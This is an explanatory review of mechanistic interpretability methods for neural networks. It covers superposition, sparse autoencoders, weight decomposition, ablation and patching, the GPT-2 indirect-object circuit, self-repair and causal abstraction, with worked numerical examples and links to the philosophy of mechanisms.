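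Whether the overlap is positive or negative matters too, as *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) points out. Five features arranged as a pentagon are 72 degrees from their neighbours, so a feature active at strength 1 adds 0.31 to the readings next to it. Setting negative readings to zero doesn't remove this error, because it is positive. The network can subtract 0.31 from every reading first, but a feature of strength 1 then reads as 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes this as a general trade-off, in which suppressing small interference also shrinks the true values.

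*Toy Models of Superposition* trained a network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. It represented more of them when they were rarely active, although they then interfered with one another.

Superposition would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic, but the clearest demonstrations of it come from toy networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still calls it a hypothesis for large language models. The toy networks may also mislead about overlap between features, because they mostly treat it as noise. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that they reinforce each other. This arrangement produces clusters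 and circles of related features, like those found in real language models. In an example from *Spectral Superposition* (2026), a network represents rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors overlap with one another, and heads overlaps with tails, but there is no overlap between the two games. The overlap within each game is part of how the network represents it, and a list of five directions leaves that out.

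Researchers can look for a direction by picking a concept and training a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect it from the activations. This finds only concepts they have thought of, and the probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with the concept. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, doesn't need a list of concepts. But it can't return more directions than the activations have dimensions, so it can't recover features in superposition.

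### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders get around this limit. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, or dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write it as

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

Here x is a list of n activations, and f(x) is a longer list of m numbers, most of which should be zero. The function σ may turn negative numbers into zero, or keep only the k largest. W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, b_enc and b_dec are lists of constants, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Each of the m units is called a latent, and its column in W_dec is the direction it stands for. The training procedure minimises

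L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × S(f(x)).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S is a penalty for using too many latents, such as the sum of their values, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

For the three features in two dimensions, an autoencoder with three latents could use f₁, f₂ and f₃ as its directions. When only feature 1 is active, x is (1, 0), the latents are 1, 0 and 0, and the reconstruction is exact. The penalty shrinks the active latent and the reconstruction slightly. If the active latent has value a, the loss is (1 − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the latent is 0.9 instead of 1. Versions that keep only the k largest latents don't need this penalty.

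Many latents are easier to interpret than neurons, and researchers have linked them into attribution graphs that trace how a model arrives at an output. But an autoencoder's reconstructions of a model's activations lose a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which OpenAI's researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder that had 16 million latents. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The latents also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on chat conversations have a good latent for refusing harmful requests, which those trained on general text tend to lack.

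Another limitation is that a latent describes only the activations at one place in the network. The autoencoder doesn't show how the weights before that place produce those activations or how the weights after it use them. It suggests what passes between the parts of the mechanism without identifying the parts.

### Whether the features are unique

Some researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find a network's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of its units divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity with autoencoders of different sizes, mainly a group of eight trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents.

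They first moved latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some latents improved the reconstruction, so they carried information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. For example, an autoencoder with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the autoencoder with 768 latents had no equivalent. Other latents made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated existing latents, and they worked only as replacements for those duplicates.

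In larger autoencoders, several narrow latents often replaced a broad one, which is known as feature splitting. In an earlier study, a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into three, including one for letters and one for digits. But Leask and colleagues also found latents in the larger autoencoders that resembled several latents in a smaller one, as if these had merged.

The sparsity penalty can explain the merging. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small autoencoder can learn six latents, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger one can learn nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. If "blue" and "square" are directions of length 1 at right angles, two latents with value 1 incur a penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" latent, which points halfway between them, needs a value of only 1.41, so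 its penalty is 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favours the combined latent even if the network treats colour and shape separately.

To test whether latents in large dictionaries combine simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the directions of the autoencoder with 49,152 latents. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German and words beginning with E, among others. Many of the resulting latents resembled those of a small autoencoder trained directly on GPT-2. The breakdown shows that many latents are partly composite, but it accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so it does not identify all their components.

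Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested whether retraining an autoencoder produces the same latents. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted two latents as the same if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent of the other runs. More training reduced the share of these unstable latents but didn't eliminate them.

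The unstable latents were active less often than the stable ones, and more of them responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

As a group, though, the unstable latents of one run lay in much the same lower-dimensional subspace as those of another. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the true features pointed in varied directions, and autoencoders recovered them almost perfectly in every run. Another twenty lay in a single plane, and the latents that represented them reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any two directions that aren't parallel are enough to describe positions on a plane, so many different directions would work, and the starting weights influence which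 ones the autoencoder learns. This shows how instability can arise, but not that every unstable latent in GPT-2 arises this way.

They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. The latents still received plausible automatic descriptions, but few of them reappeared from run to run. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that a latent is a real part. Reappearance across runs is better evidence, but it doesn't answer Leask and colleagues' objection, because a "blue square" latent could reappear in every run of a large autoencoder and still be a product of the dictionary's size.

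### Dividing the weights

The weights carry out the computation, so some researchers divide them instead. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and writes it as a sum of components. The network's mechanisms, on this proposal, are the components that give the shortest description of what it does on each input, averaged over the training data. (The word here means something closer to a component than to a whole mechanism.) A good decomposition has to meet three criteria:

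- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: the network needs as few components as possible on any one input.
- Simplicity: each component involves as little machinery as possible, for example by staying within one layer.

Faithfulness alone doesn't pick out a division. The simplest case is a table of weights that takes two numbers and passes them on unchanged:

[1 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1] = [0.5 0.5; 0.5 0.5] + [0.5 −0.5; −0.5 0.5],

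where a semicolon separates rows. In the first division, each component passes on one of the numbers. In the other, one component passes on what the two numbers have in common and the other passes on their difference. If one of the two numbers is always zero, the first division is more minimal, because one component is enough for any input. If the numbers are always either equal or opposite, as in (1, 1) and (1, −1), the other division is. The right components depend on the inputs as well as on the weights.

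The attribution-based method had practical problems. Each component took as much memory as the entire network, researchers had to guess in advance how many were active at once, and the method estimated their importance with gradients, which are often inaccurate. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced it with a method that divides each table of weights W into much smaller pieces:

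W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ.

Each piece, called a subcomponent, measures how far the incoming activations point along v and outputs that amount in the direction u. There can be more subcomponents than W has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition. A small auxiliary network predicts each subcomponent's importance g on the current input, between 0 and 1. Training multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, and penalises any change in the network's output. A subcomponent with g = 1 therefore stays intact, while one with g = 0 may be weakened by any amount. A second penalty keeps the values of g low. The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks.

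In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied a harder version of the test to a language model. It also searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal does the most damage. This enforces another criterion, mechanistic faithfulness, which requires the important components to be sufficient no matter which of the others are present. If two components push the output in opposite directions and cancel out, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone does, so both count as important.

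Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and divided 24 weight tables, all except those that convert tokens to activations and back. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and on average 205 at each token. Many had recognisable roles. One responds to "and", "or" and "but". Unlike sparse autoencoders, the method didn't split its units further when more were available. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted by a different threshold) as the number available rose eightfold. An overly narrow subcomponent fails the removal test, because others like it distort the output when they are switched back on.

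The decomposition was still rough. With only the important subcomponents switched on, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. Its output also held up only against a short search for damaging combinations, although Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete robustness is desirable.

It also did not remove the dependence on starting values. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reports that decomposing this model from two different random starts gave best-matching subcomponents whose directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5, well below the 0.7 that Gerasimov and colleagues required for a match between latents.

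Later methods reached larger networks through compromises. Vigouroux and Sharkey, for example, decompose only what a network uses on chosen inputs and leave the rest as a single remainder. In a 12-layer model, they found 248 subcomponents involved in completing "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", the usual abbreviations in Python code. When they swapped the output directions of two pairs of these subcomponents, the model completed the first line with "pd" and the second with "np", while its predictions for most other text hardly changed. The training hadn't optimised for this result, so it is good evidence that these subcomponents do what they seemed to do.

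In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tie each weight component to a feature of the activations, arguing that the weights alone can be divided in many ways. They drop the requirements that the components add up to the weights and that unused ones be removable in any combination. To test whether components were interpretable, they gave a language model four examples that activate one component and a fifth that activates a different one, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 62 per cent of the time for one weight table in Gemma-2-2B and 57 per cent for one in Qwen-3-8B. With components found by Bushnaq and colleagues' method, it scored 20 and 22 per cent respectively, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

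| Method | Largest network | How much of it |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution-based (2025) | Toy networks | All |
| Stochastic (2025) | GPT-2 small | One layer |
| Adversarial (Bushnaq and colleagues, 2026) | 4 layers, 67 million parameters | All except the token tables |
| | Qwen-3-8B | One weight table, with interpretability near chance |
| Targeted (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) | 12 layers, 85 million parameters without the token tables | What it uses on two prompts |
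| Activation-supported (Cao and colleagues, 2026) | GPT-2 small | 72 weight tables, under weaker criteria |
| | Qwen-3-8B | One weight table |

### Must there be one right division?

Sharkey and colleagues hope to carve networks "at their joints", meaning into their natural parts. They think a better theory of why networks perform well on new inputs might show where the joints are, and that engineers might then train networks that come "pre-carved", for example by keeping most of the weights at zero. But they are not sure that superposition is more than a useful idea. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly say in a footnote that one must first accept that true mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

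In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that there is "One True Decomposition" of a neural network. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and no single level is the mechanistic one. Which level matters most depends on the researchers' goal, such as controlling a model's outputs or detecting deception. Williams and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. On this view, feature splitting isn't necessarily a fault, since a broad latent for mathematical text and several narrow latents for branches of mathematics may both be useful.

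The New Mechanists hold that the phenomenon being explained determines the parts. The heart divides into different parts when we explain its pumping than when we explain its sounds, and a table that passes on two numbers divides differently for different inputs. But this principle doesn't make all divisions of a network equally good. Two autoencoders that differ only in their starting weights describe the same activations with the same number of latents, so if they learn different directions, a difference in purpose can't explain it. When the directions vary but the subspace doesn't, the subspace is the better candidate for a part.

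Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. A researcher who finds a selective neuron should check whether the other neurons still carry out the same computation without it, and one who finds a pattern across many neurons should check whether a few of them would be enough.

The same approach could settle whether "blue square" is one part or two. If later layers use "blue" the same way whatever the shape, then colour is a separate component for the task of naming colours. If they respond only to the combination, it isn't. An autoencoder's loss can't distinguish these cases, because it depends only on the activations in one place, not on how the rest of the network uses them.

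## Interventions that test whether a part matters

To find out whether later layers use "blue" separately from "square", a researcher has to change one of the two and see what happens to the output. Neuroscientists test parts of the brain in the same way. Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) turned their practice into a criterion called mutual manipulability. A part of a system is a component of the mechanism for a phenomenon if changing either the part or the phenomenon changes the other.

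The roundworm *C. elegans* backs up when something touches its head, and a sensory neuron called ALML is one of the parts involved. In a bottom-up experiment, the experimenter silences the neuron to see whether the worm still backs up, or stimulates it to see whether the worm backs up without a touch. In a top-down experiment, the experimenter touches the worm's head and records the neuron's activity. Results from only one kind of experiment can mislead. Blood flow in the brain changes when someone performs a mental task, but preventing the change would not stop the person from performing it, so Craver rules out blood flow as a component.

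### Acting on a whole without acting on its parts

Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, object that top-down experiments can't do what Craver's criterion requires. Craver borrowed Woodward's notion of an ideal intervention, which requires an experimenter testing whether X affects Y to change X without affecting Y by any route that bypasses X. When someone touches a mimosa leaf, cells at its base release potassium and lose pressure, their tissue collapses, and the leaf folds. The folding consists of these changes, so nobody can make the leaf fold without changing at least one of them. A touch therefore acts on the folding and the cells together. Taken strictly, the criterion implies that nothing, including the leaf's movement, has components.

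Most mechanists reject the solution that wholes and their parts cause each other, because a cause has to be distinct from its effect. Baumgartner and Gebharter instead argue that if experimenters can't change the whole without also changing some of its parts, the best explanation may be that the whole consists of those parts.

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, offer a simpler repair. They describe a phenomenon as a process that leads from an input to an output, here from the touch to the reversal. A top-down experiment then intervenes on the input, which lies outside the mechanism, so it raises no special problem. A component is whatever lies causally between the input and the output, an idea that Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, had already proposed. Four results together are enough to establish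 that a part is a component:

- When the experimenter supplies the input but blocks the part, the output changes or fails to occur.
- When the experimenter stimulates the part, the output occurs.
- When the experimenter supplies the input and the output occurs, the part is active too.
- The part's activity is of the same kind, and in overlapping ranges, in all three experiments.

The carry out of stage 2 in the four-bit adder meets all four conditions. For 6 + 3, the carry is 1, and holding it at 0 changes the answer from 9 to 5. For 4 + 1, the carry is 0, and forcing it to 1 changes the answer from 5 to 9. The fourth condition is easy to meet here because a carry has only two values, but it matters more for neurons. Extreme stimulation can kill the neuron ALML, whereas touching the worm's head only makes it fire faster.

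Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, reply that the repair gives up what made Craver's criterion interesting. It turns components into ordinary intermediate causes, whereas Craver wanted a separate, non-causal relation between a whole and its parts. They also point out that the new criterion can't show that something is *not* a component. Craver and colleagues accept that real components can fail their tests. For instance, removing one kidney hardly affects the concentration of the blood because the other takes over.

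The first objection matters little for neural networks, because researchers want to find intermediate causes, the internal steps that lead from a prompt to an answer. The prompt is the input, the scores for possible next tokens are the output, and researchers can experiment on every activation in between. The second objection is more serious, because researchers often leave a part out of an explanation when removing it from the network has no effect.

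### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation corresponds to blocking a part. Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros, mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on some other text. These methods remove different information. For example, if the prompts contain different names, mean ablation removes information about which name a head has found but not that it has found one. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses a narrower ablation that makes a head attend equally to every token so far. The head still passes on information but no longer selects which tokens it comes from.

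Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from another:

1. Run the network on a clean prompt, such as "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a book to", and store its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt with a different answer, here the same sentence with "Mary handed a book to" at the end.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with the stored one and recompute everything that depends on it.
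4. Measure how far the output moves towards the clean answer.

The usual measure is based on logits, which are the raw scores a language model converts into probabilities. If D is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", then

share restored = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted).

Suppose D is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one, and patching one head raises the corrupted value to 0.7. The patch has restored 4.2 of the 7-point difference, or 60 per cent. The percentages for different heads need not add up to 100, so this result doesn't show that the head is responsible for 60 per cent of the difference.

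Researchers who patch in only one direction can miss parts that matter. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, patching one clean head into the corrupted run restores the answer, but patching one corrupted head into the clean run changes nothing, because the other head still works. If the answer needs both heads, patching in one clean head doesn't restore it, but patching in one corrupted head breaks it.

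### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known use of these methods. It studies how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, and a gap of that size makes it about 35 times as probable as the wrong name.

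They worked backwards from the output with a more selective method called path patching. It replaces a head's output only along its direct route to a chosen target, which excludes effects that pass through other heads. They first found the heads that act directly on the output, then the heads that act on those, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Heads | What they do in the example |
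|---|---|
| Previous-token | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | Produce a similar signal by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | Pass the signal on to the last token, which steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
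| Negative name mover | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Raise the score of "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues also tested what some of the heads do. When they simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. In another experiment, changing the position indicated by the signal from the duplicate-token and induction heads lowered the logit difference almost as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. These heads therefore mainly pass on where the repeated name first occurred rather than which name it was.

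They then judged the circuit by three criteria. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the whole model M, and let F(C) be that of the circuit C when mean ablation has removed every head outside C.

Faithfulness requires F(C) to be close to F(M). The circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. But a smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads was about as faithful, so passing this test doesn't show that a circuit includes everything the model uses.

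A circuit is complete if removing any set of its heads from both the circuit and the full model leaves the two performing similarly. If a model has two redundant circuits and a researcher has found only one, removing all the heads in that one leaves the researcher's circuit empty while the model still works. Wang and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit did well when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the sets that made the circuit and the model differ most, the difference reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference.

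Minimality requires every head to make a difference, at least when some other heads are missing. Every head did, but for some the difference was only about 1 per cent.

If the model finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, as the circuit implies, repeating both names should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made GPT-2 prefer the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate fell to 0.4 per cent. This is good evidence for the role of duplicate detection, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people could have found such examples without the circuit.

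The explanation leaves out the blocks of ordinary units, which stayed switched on throughout. Removing any single block other than the first did little harm, but removing all the blocks after the first made the model unable to do the task.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. It finds that the faithfulness score depends heavily on whether heads or connections are ablated. GPT-2 small's measured success rate also varies between studies. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) found that the model answered only 79.7 per cent of that study's prompts correctly. A faithfulness score therefore applies to the particular prompts, ablation and measure used.

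### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5 per cent, because later backup heads took over. The researchers suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused this. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between layers in models trained without dropout.

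Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on ordinary text. Because the residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, they could estimate how much each head adds directly to the logit of the correct next token. They called this its direct effect, and defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect.

Suppose a head's direct effect on a logit is 0.5, and ablating the head reduces this effect to zero. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Ablating each head in Pythia-1B, an open language model, over a million tokens of text showed that the model partly made up for the loss of many of them. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

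Part of this repair involves no other head or unit. Before a transformer computes its logits, a step called layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the new number S′ is lower and everything left in the stream counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

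If S/S′ is 1.02, the original logit is 15 and the head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0, the logit changes by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2 per cent change in scale therefore offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this effect compensates for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average.

Self-repair also occurs because some components normally work against others. If one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair after the removal of the name movers to the two negative name movers, which respond in this way. Single units can also contribute to self-repair. In the last block of Llama-7B, which has 11,008 units, the unit that compensated most made up for at least 10 per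 cent of a particular head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases examined.

Self-repair conflicts with the assumption that researchers can change one part without changing the others. Baumgartner and Gebharter note that mutual manipulability requires experimenters to cancel out any compensating responses. Woodward similarly requires that changing the rule for one component leave the rules for the others intact. The statement that the backup heads don't copy names in this task, for example, becomes false when researchers remove the name movers.

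However, the weights haven't changed, so each head still computes the same function of its inputs. A rule such as "copy the name unless an earlier head already has" might therefore hold both before and after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda found some support for this. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads copied names too. The backup heads also copied names in some ordinary text, so they don't serve only as backups. A description of each head that ignores the others fails here, but an explanation by parts could still work.

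Researchers can prevent compensation by freezing later components at their original activations. But this measures a head's direct effect, not what the model would do without the head. Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is usually too incomplete to hide the most important heads, though it could lead researchers to misjudge borderline ones. They also warn that ablation can create activations that no real input would produce, so some apparent repair may be a side effect of the experiment. Craver and colleagues' matching condition is meant to exclude this problem.

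### Searching for the smallest circuit

Testing every possible circuit is infeasible. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10^43 subsets, and even the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit form 67 million.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether a cleverer method could avoid such a search. They studied multilayer perceptrons, networks of ordinary units without attention heads. They proved that many versions of the problem, including finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour, have no efficient method that works in every case, given standard assumptions in computer science. Many versions remain this hard even when an approximate answer is enough. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) reported a similar result for models of biological circuits,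 in which signals can travel in loops.

These results concern the worst case. The circuits of a particular trained network may be much easier to find, but researchers can't count on that, and they usually can't tell whether a circuit they have found is the smallest. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) therefore presents algorithms that provably reach weaker goals. A locally minimal circuit stops working if it loses any single part. A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one part it can't do without, and finding one can be quick. Suppose a researcher switches off the heads of GPT-2 small in a fixed order. The model works with all its heads and fails with none, so at some point switching off one more head must break it. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in at most eight tests.

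*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) infers connections from recorded activations, without any interventions. This takes much less computation, because the amount grows with the number of pairs of locations rather than the number of subsets. But a statistical link between two activations is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes one of them.

The smallest circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour may not fully explain it. If the network has two redundant circuits, the smallest circuit contains only one of them and leaves out parts that the network uses, just as a description of one kidney would leave out half of the body's system for regulating the blood.

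### Present, used, relevant, and for what

An ablation that changes the output shows that the ablated part matters, but not what it does. Hu and colleagues distinguish five claims that need separate evidence: that a network represents some information, that it uses this information, that a component affects the behaviour, that the component performs a particular operation, and that the components depend on one another in a particular way.

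A probe can show only that information is present in a network. Researchers can detect an object's category from activity in many parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. To show that a network uses the information, researchers have to remove or change it and observe the effect. Wang and colleagues did this by altering the position signal.

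Even a large effect can leave a component's role unclear. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one brain region disrupts singing immediately, but the birds recover over several days when researchers destroy the region permanently. The immediate disruption therefore doesn't show that the region is needed for song, because sudden silencing also disturbs other areas that receive signals from it. An ablated network doesn't recover this way, since its weights are fixed, but the result of the ablation still depends on how the remaining parts respond. Hu and colleagues recommend stating which operation a component performs, then predicting what should change after an intervention and what should stay the same. The test of the position signal checked both kinds of prediction, and found that altering the position mattered while altering the name hardly did.

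Identifying each component's role still doesn't show how the components work together. When a mouse has to wait before making a movement, neurons on both sides of an area at the front of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. Each side might maintain this activity by itself, both might hold it redundantly, or each might depend on the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover before the wait was over. Either side can therefore maintain the activity and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side at a time would have made each look dispensable, and ablating a neural network's attention heads one at a time carries the same risk.

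## Matching an algorithm to a network

If researchers show what each component of a network does and how the components work together, they have shown that the network follows a particular algorithm. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a claim is true. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) use it to test whether an algorithm that people can understand matches what happens inside the network. When researchers change a step in the algorithm and make the corresponding change in the network, both should give the same output.

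### Adding three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary network that adds three digits, x, y and z. Perhaps it first computes S = x + y and then adds z. To test this, researchers pick a place in the network that might hold S. They run the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and store the activations at that place. Then they run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but replace the activations at that place with the stored ones. In the algorithm, S is now 9 and z is still 3, so the network should output 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. This procedure, called an interchange intervention, works like activation patching, except that researchers use the algorithm to predict exactly what the output should become.

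One such test proves little. With these inputs, the output would also be 12 if the place held y + z or x + z. A less regular source input tells them apart:

| What the place holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| y + z | 12 | 17 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 20 |

Three digits give 1,000 possible inputs, and therefore a million pairs of base and source. The algorithm fits exactly if the network's output matches the algorithm's for every pair, and if some other place in the network passes the same tests for z.

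In general, an alignment gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of activations and a rule for translating them into the variable's value. Some activations may belong to no variable. If τ translates the state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions in the same way, the requirement is

τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

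for every intervention i that has a counterpart in the algorithm. Trained networks rarely meet this exactly, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy:

accuracy = interventions after which the two outputs agree / interventions tried.

If the base and the source are always the same input, this is just the network's ordinary accuracy.

A variable may be spread over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a rotation of the activations that puts each variable on its own axes. Suppose the sum of two neurons' activations encodes S and their difference encodes something else. If the activations are (3, 1) for the base and (5, 5) for the source, replacing only S should give (6, 4), which has the source's sum, 10, and the base's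 difference, 2. Swapping either neuron's activation alone would change both the sum and the difference.

### What this adds to the mapping requirement

Kaplan and Craver required a model's variables to correspond to parts of the mechanism, and the dependencies between those variables to correspond to causal relations between the parts. Causal abstraction turns this requirement into a test with a numerical result. The alignment specifies which activations count as S = 9. The interventions also create combinations that no ordinary input produces, such as S = 9 from one run with z = 3 from another, and the algorithm has to predict the network's output for these too.

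The theory also defines precisely what it means to leave out detail. Geiger and Ibeling's paper proves that any alignment is equivalent to ignoring some of the network's variables, merging others into groups, and treating different values as the same. But the theory gives no rule for how much detail to leave out. For example, a network that computes x + y + z matches itself perfectly, and it also matches an algorithm that computes the sum in a single step.

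In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tested the example on GPT-2 small, which they trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They looked for each possible partial sum in each of the network's 12 layers. The network stored the three numbers separately up to layer 4, and only the total was left by layer 11. In between, x + y fitted better than the other pairs, probably because the model processes text from left to right, but it fitted only partly. The single-step algorithm scored 100 per cent in every layer, but it doesn't explain how the network computes the total.

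As they note, a score of, say, 70 per cent is hard to interpret, because the algorithm might be mostly right or completely misleading. They therefore assign different algorithms to different inputs and leave the remaining inputs unexplained. On a second task, evaluating logical formulas, some single algorithms matched perfectly on at most half of the 64 possible inputs, while a combination of two covered 75 per cent. Assigning algorithms this way shows where each one applies. However, the procedure chooses the inputs by how well the algorithms score on them, so it doesn't explain why the network would treat those inputs differently.

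### Addition on a circle

The best-known example of researchers recovering a trained network's algorithm in detail involves modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock the modulus is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs. It got nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, a delay known as grokking.

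The network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. With modulus 12, each step is 30°, and the cosine and sine of the angle represent the number:

10 → (cos 300°, sin 300°) = (0.5, −0.87)

3 → (cos 90°, sin 90°) = (0, 1)

Two identities from trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

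The point (0.87, 0.5) lies at 30°, which is the angle for 1. The network then scores every possible answer c:

score(c) = 0.87 × cos(30° × c) + 0.5 × sin(30° × c) = cos(30° × (10 + 3 − c)).

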